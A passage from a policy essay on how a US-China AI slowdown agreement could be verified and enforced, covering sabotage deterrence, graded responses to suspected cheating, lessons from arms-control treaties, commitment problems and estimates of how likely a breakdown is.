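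They also report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a country loses about as much by halting voluntarily as it would if an attack ended its programme, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt. This objection is weaker in a mutual slowdown, because a country that complies also benefits from its rival slowing down.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) criticises the use of fully automated research as the trigger for an attack, because it is about the latest point at which a rival could react, and a country could approach it in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months to years, and that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. MIRI prefers earlier triggers, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An agreement would make such triggers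 easier to define, since both sides would already have a list of permitted sites and training runs.

Even a successful attack may only delay the project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether states could keep repeating their sabotage and whether governments would develop the sabotage methods in time.

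Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a project might avoid attack by moving underground or spreading its training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. That is a good answer for the largest sites, but a weaker one for a covert project with tens of thousands of chips, because satellites might not find it and a country can't sabotage a site it hasn't located.

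Hidden sites also increase the danger of attacking the wrong one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a state fires missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes its rival is training a secret model there. They expect states to become more likely to choose missiles as laboratories get harder to hack. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons.

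*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review by Delaney, estimates a 25% chance that threats or attacks of this kind would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate multiplies three personal judgments: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then act strongly enough to cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Delaney also notes that supporters of sabotage might avoid the highest level of laboratory security, so that rivals can see what is happening and intervene without missiles. A leader that did so would give up much of the protection against theft that lengthens its response window.

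Two American companies could not use this kind of deterrence, because sabotaging a competitor is a crime. They would depend on regulators and courts to stop a company that cheated.

Some analysts would rather make a rival's advance less dangerous than threaten to stop it by force. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. Stronger cyber defences and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike might increase the lead a cheating side needs to win. In Gan's model, a larger required lead would make an agreement between equal rivals last longer. Unlike a threat of sabotage, these defences would work even if nobody found a covert project.

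### Responding to suspicion in steps

Most evidence of cheating will be ambiguous, so the parties need responses short of a full race. According to Gan, a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement could apply the same distinctions in four steps. The evidence thresholds are judgments, because no such agreement has tested them.

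| Step | Evidence it should need | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One sign that could be innocent, such as a few missing chips or an unusual number of failed replays | Ask for records and an explanation within days |
| Special inspection | An unconvincing answer, or signs from two independent sources | Visit a named site at short notice, whether or not its owner declared it |
| Partial resumption | Refusal of the inspection, or confirmed undeclared chips above the agreed tolerance | Restart a fixed amount of research, with inspectors present |
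| Full restart | Confirmed capability research large enough to threaten the other side's position, or expulsion of the inspectors | End all restraint |

Either side could query the other on the basis of an intelligence agency's tip without revealing the tip's source. A full restart should require evidence that the accusing side can show to others, since a cheat could otherwise invent an accusation as an excuse to leave the agreement.

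Gan's payoffs suggest how sure a country should be that its rival is cheating before it restarts fully. If the rival answers any restart by racing, restarting is worth 1.0 whether or not the rival had cheated. Waiting is worth 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if it is cheating successfully. Restarting is therefore better only if the country is at least 79% sure. The threshold would be higher if waiting gave inspectors another chance to find proof in time.

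One or two suspicious signs would rarely justify that much confidence. Suppose a country initially sees a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and each new sign is four times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is honest. One sign raises the probability to 17%, two to 46%, three to 77% and four to 93%. This assumes the signs are independent, so two satellite images of the same cooling tower would count as one.

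The leader would restart on weaker evidence than the trailing developer because it has less to fear from a race. If the leader would have 60% of control both in a pause and in a race, its threshold for restarting falls to 72%, while the trailing developer's rises to 90%. The trailing developer so has good reason to want the agreement to specify the standard of proof, and perhaps to have a neutral panel apply it.

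Careful investigation also leaves less time to respond. If a query takes two weeks, a special inspection six weeks, and restarting another month, the total delay is about three months. The slowdown in Gan's main example would then stop being worthwhile around month 7 instead of month 18.9. Developers could save some of that time by starting to recall staff and prepare chips as soon as they sent a query, if the agreement allowed it and inspectors could watch.

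The leader can also protect itself by partly resuming research while the facts are still unclear. If it used 5% of its compute for capability research instead of the usual 50%, it would advance at about 32% of full speed. If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, that would be slightly faster than China's own research would run, so the leader would not fall behind. A smaller suspected project would justify a smaller response.

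If the suspicion proved false, the leader would have gained an unfair capability advantage over an honest rival. The parties could agree in advance to keep any new model under joint seal and delete it if the inspection found no violation. The leader's researchers would still remember what they had learned, so the rival might also ask for extra time to do the same amount of research.

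## How agreements break down and what the early signs are

Many agreements start to fail long before anyone proves a breach, so even a developer that has prepared for defection needs to recognise the early signs. The table lists six ways an agreement can break down, with signs and remedies. These signs and remedies are judgments based mainly on what happened to earlier arms-control agreements.

| Route to failure | Early sign | Term that would help |
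|---|---|---|
| No entry: the rivals talk but never sign | Joint statements without numbers or dates | A small first step with a deadline, such as exchanging chip counts |
| Secret cheating | Chips, staff or electricity use that the records don't explain | Short-notice inspections of undeclared sites |
| Open withdrawal | Leaders call the agreement a bad bargain, or a party buys more chips than its permitted work needs | A long notice period, with inspectors in place until it ends |
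| Gradual loosening | Exemptions grow and inspections lapse while the limits stay on paper | Exemptions that expire unless both sides renew them |
| Disputed evidence | The same query comes back without an answer | A panel that must rule by a fixed date |
| A third party that never signed | An outsider's models get close to the signatories' | Chip sales only to countries that join, and an agreed rise in the limits if an outsider gets too close |

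The United States and China are still on the first route. Friedman thinks Plan A would attract Beijing because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reason. American sceptics already make that case. An essay published by NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, argues that China gains if it tries to speed up while everyone else slows down. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

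Nuclear talks have stalled over a similar disagreement. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* explains that China stayed out of the limits on American and Russian weapons because its own arsenal was much smaller. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said in November 2026 that when he asks China to stop building warheads, it asks the United States to give up 2,000. The same article reports that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. A trailing AI developer could likewise ask the leader to cut first, while the leader asks for a freeze.

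### Why a promise loses force when power shifts

An agreement that suits both sides when they sign can still fail if they expect the balance of power to change. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises because no authority can force a state to keep its word. Its rival therefore has to judge whether the state will still want to keep its promise later. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the state will not want to after a sufficiently large and rapid shift in power.

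Suppose two states divide 100 units of benefit every year for ten years. If they fight now, the stronger state gets 60 a year, the weaker one gets 30, and the other 10 are lost. Both would do better under a peaceful split that gives the stronger state 65 and the weaker one 35. But next year the weaker state will become the stronger one. It could then get 60 a year by fighting, so it would accept no less than that in a peaceful split, leaving its rival at most 40.

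If the state that is strong today waited a year, it would lose at least 20 a year for nine years, or 180 in total. Its rival can offer it at most the whole 100 this year, which is only 40 more than it would get by fighting. So it fights now, even though its rival would gladly promise it more. If its position slipped by only 4 a year, waiting a year would cost it 36, and its rival could cover that.

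In an AI agreement, fighting could mean returning to the race or sabotaging the rival. If the trailing developer is gaining compute, the leader has a reason to act early. Under Plan A, China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half. China could sincerely promise not to race with the extra chips, but a later Chinese government would still have them and could decide differently. The United States might therefore prefer to restart the race while its advantage was still large. A fixed ratio of chips would prevent the shift but give China less reason to sign. If the parties raised China's share slowly, each year's change might be small enough for China to offer something in return.

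When the leader is close to a breakthrough, the trailing developer has reason to act early. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, a rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but both sides know the promise will be worthless once it is dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state on the verge of superintelligence and finds a significant risk that its rivals would attack first. If a pause stopped the leader one training run short of a breakthrough, its rivals would fear throughout the pause that it could soon become dominant. This is a reason to pause earlier, when a secret restart would take longer to give the leader a decisive advantage.

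In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders who believe a rival's AI is about to disarm them could attack even if they are wrong. In the same collection, Fearon doubts that AI will shift power so far. He argues that even a state with far better AI could not reliably destroy or block all of a rival's nuclear weapons, so it could not safely invade. If both governments accepted this, the trailing side would have less reason to panic and a promise of restraint would be easier to believe.

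Powell finds the same mechanism when states bargain over things that affect their future bargaining power. Compute is one of these, because the chips an agreement allocates would also determine who wins if the agreement failed. But the parties can limit this shift in power directly by controlling how fast each side adds chips.

### Four arms-control agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to report or a forum for raising concerns. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

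The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention but ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff while it was a party. After about six years of negotiations on an inspection protocol, the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. A ban on dangerous AI research would have the same weakness if it had no inspections, since the work needs no distinctive buildings and has many legitimate uses.

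Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Routine inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, later said that the missile's range was just under the 500-kilometre limit, and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty's commission for such disputes failed to resolve them, according to Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China. The United States had detected the violation but could not get Russia to reverse it, so an AI agreement should specify what the complying side may do while a violation continues, such as restarting a fixed amount of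 research.

In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018, under a new president, and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The deal let any of the other participants restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the terms, but Iran's only real response to an American exit was to stop complying too. A trailing AI developer would be in the same position unless it had benefits that the leader could not take back.

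The Iran deal was a political commitment that the US Senate never ratified. Deep Cuts argues that legally binding treaties are harder to leave and can shape policy for decades, as a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the United States also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had ratified, so ratification can slow an exit without preventing it.

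New START shows how an agreement can weaken in stages. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. In an essay about three years before the treaty expired, Ifft warned that the two sides might waste the time they had to negotiate a replacement.

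Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but Trump declined and said he would seek a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two sides reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

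In November the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026, nothing has replaced New START.

New START's inspections stopped almost six years before its limits ended, and their loss was the early sign of breakdown. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, argues that a new treaty should focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. AI developers could similarly let the inspection terms of an agreement outlast its limits. Each side would then still see how fast the other was moving after a slowdown ended, and might avoid racing because it overestimated the other's progress.

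### How evidence of cheating gets explained away

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they presented their evidence to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team of scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet government could maintain its innocent explanation for 13 years because nobody from outside could visit the site.

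AI inspectors would face similar explanations. Missing chips could be a clerical error, a failed replay could be a hardware fault, and a rapid rise in test scores could come from permitted safety work. Plausible explanations like these greatly weaken the evidence. In the earlier example, four independent signs were enough to justify a full restart because each was four times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest party. If plausible explanations reduced that ratio to 1.5, inspectors would need 11 signs to justify the same response.

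The government that would make the accusation may also prefer not to know about a violation, because an accusation could end an agreement its leaders negotiated, send markets down and force those leaders to choose between a race and a humiliating climbdown. Plan A describes hypothetical failures in which the monitoring often works but officials ignore it. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders approve a weak safety case because they want to believe it. The officials who investigate a query should therefore not be the ones who must defend the agreement in public.

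A weak accusation can also do harm. American officials allege that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". Similarly, a developer that wanted to leave a slowdown could use a disputed finding as an excuse.

The parties can settle some of these arguments in advance, for example by defining how many missing chips amount to a violation and giving a panel 30 days to rule. They could also apply the rule from replay more widely, so that an owner who refuses to produce a requested record of any kind fails the check, which puts the burden on the party that holds the information. One review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that cheating will become harder once lie detection works well, since a cheater would need an excuse for refusing the test. It also notes that AI will be little help with enforcement at the start of the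 deal, when both sides have the least experience of telling a fault from a breach.

### Pressure from investors, elections and the military

A slowdown leaves companies with expensive chips that they can't use as planned. At about $40,000 each, a leader's 900,000 H100s would have cost $36 billion. If the company used half of them for research and wrote them off over five years, a full freeze on capability research would leave it with $3.6 billion a year in costs for chips producing no new models. Using some of them to serve customers or do safety research would ease the pressure. Otherwise the company would have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions, or to describe capability research as product development. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against US export controls on its chips. Forethought expects far more resistance to any penalty that would destroy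 data centres.

Companies can also loosen their own rules while still talking about restraint, as Anthropic did when it made its promise to pause depend on competitors. Inspectors should look for changes in what a company lets others check. If a slowdown agreement set minimum shares for safety research, a company that cancelled an outside check of those shares, as Anthropic did with METR's, would be giving a clear warning sign.

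Elections can replace the government that made the agreement. Any ten-year agreement would span at least two US presidential elections, and the US withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal after the first one. Public support for slowing AI is strong now. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast. But a successful slowdown might weaken that support, because voters would see fewer alarming incidents and more of the drawbacks. An agreement that brought visible benefits, such as continued access to medical uses of AI, would give a new president more to lose by leaving.

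Military agencies would have a different reason to be reluctant to accept a limit on AI. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what determines military power. Inspections are also difficult because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, call this a "dead zone" for arms control, since inspectors could not check one without seeing the other. To let inspectors tell the two apart, they propose that leading states and companies require military systems to use distinct hardware or carry verifiable watermarks. That would make a military exemption easier to define, but a government could still cheat by training a civilian model and adapting it for military use later.

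Even a small exemption can undo a strict limit. If the leader had 900,000 chips and its military could keep 5% of them outside inspection, the 45,000 exempt chips would equal the number the leader could use for capability research under the AI Futures Project's 5% limit. Counting exempt chips towards each side's total would at least stop the exemption from growing unnoticed.

Disputes over other issues can also interrupt an agreement. China did not follow up its November 2023 nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and the United States broke off a dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Inspectors and technical staff would need a standing arrangement to keep working when political talks stop.

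### Developers outside the agreement

A slowdown gives competitors outside the agreement time to catch up. Two American companies that slowed together might lose their lead to a third, and the United States and China could eventually face the same problem with Europe. Forethought raises the European case in its criticism of Plan A. If Europe built data centres partly within China's reach, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to rely on China, which might instead join Europe in breaking the deal.

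A coalition can start without the most powerful states. Wan and colleagues describe how supporters of a ban on cluster munitions set a two-year deadline, let states vote and included civil society groups. As a result, no single country could block the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and 111 states signed it. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons. Wan and colleagues think the convention has still damaged the reputation of countries that use them. A similar AI treaty might set inspection standards, but it would do little to slow development if the countries with most of the chips stayed out.

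### How likely a breakdown is

The AI Futures Project's members consider breakdown a larger risk than covert projects. One Plan A author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. Another estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or be on course to do so and force the parties to respond.

Both figures are judgments. The 50% for breakdown comes from a study of how such deals might decline. The 20% for a covert project getting ahead reflects the group's estimate of how much compute such a project could divert, and the possibility that neither country would try. The person who made the 20% estimate thinks outcomes after a breakdown would be about 1.3 times as good as those after a covert project got ahead. Weighting a covert success 1.3 times as heavily would raise it only from 20 to 26,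 about half of the 50 for breakdown.

If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance of collapse over ten years would mean about 6.7% a year. A two-year pause would have an 87% chance of surviving, and a 30-year halt would have a 12.5% chance. This helps explain why the group prefers Plan A to a complete halt. It thinks even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, so it wants to use the time to build safer and more capable models. Supporters of a halt could reply that letting capabilities grow gives the parties more to gain by leaving the deal.

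Past treaties provide only a rough check on the 50% estimate. The INF Treaty lasted about 31 years, the Washington Naval Treaty about 14, and the Iran deal less than three before the United States left. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, though one of its founders violated it from the start. The estimate also counts serious degradation as failure, and by that standard New START had failed well before it expired.

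### When a failed slowdown is worse than none

When a slowdown agreement fails, developers can have more compute than they had when it began. Suppose compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, as in Gan's model. A transition to superhuman AI that would have taken 18 months without a pause would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year one. Researchers would have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. Plan A lets compute grow for much longer, so its collapse could lead to a far faster transition.

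Forethought also warns that a country that left Plan A could immediately use all the published algorithms that the parties had banned as too dangerous. It adds that more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to attempt a very rapid advance, so each would have more rivals to fear.

The leader might also have used up its lead. If it slowed alone, or complied while a rival cheated, it would return to a closer race, in which both sides would have more reason to cut safety. Political support might also be gone, since voters and officials who had made sacrifices for one failed slowdown could refuse to try another, even if the danger had become more obvious. One Plan A author concludes that a slowdown that starts too early or has poor rules can do more harm than good, but still expects a simple one to be better than nothing.

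These downsides have to be compared with what would happen without a slowdown. The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if Plan A goes well for ten years, 50% under a crude ten-year cap on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. If the plan has a 50% chance of breaking down and a further 20% chance of losing to a covert project, it has a 30% chance of going well. On these estimates, the plan would be worth trying even if both failures always ended in disaster, because it would still bring a great future 28.5% of the time, compared with 20% without a slowdown.

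Someone less worried about AI would reach a different answer. If the chance of a good outcome without a slowdown were 90%, a plan with a 50% risk of breakdown would help only if the chance of a good outcome after a breakdown stayed above 85%. Forethought similarly argues that extra speed adds little danger if disaster is almost certain anyway, but a lot if the default path is slow and fairly safe.

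Safety research done during a pause can still be useful after the agreement breaks down. In Gan's simulation, that research provided most of the benefit of a 12-month pause by the leader, at least if the first country to finish ends the danger. Publishing safety results as they appear would preserve more of the gain, since both sides would have them if the race resumed. Limiting new chips during the pause would also help by slowing any restart.
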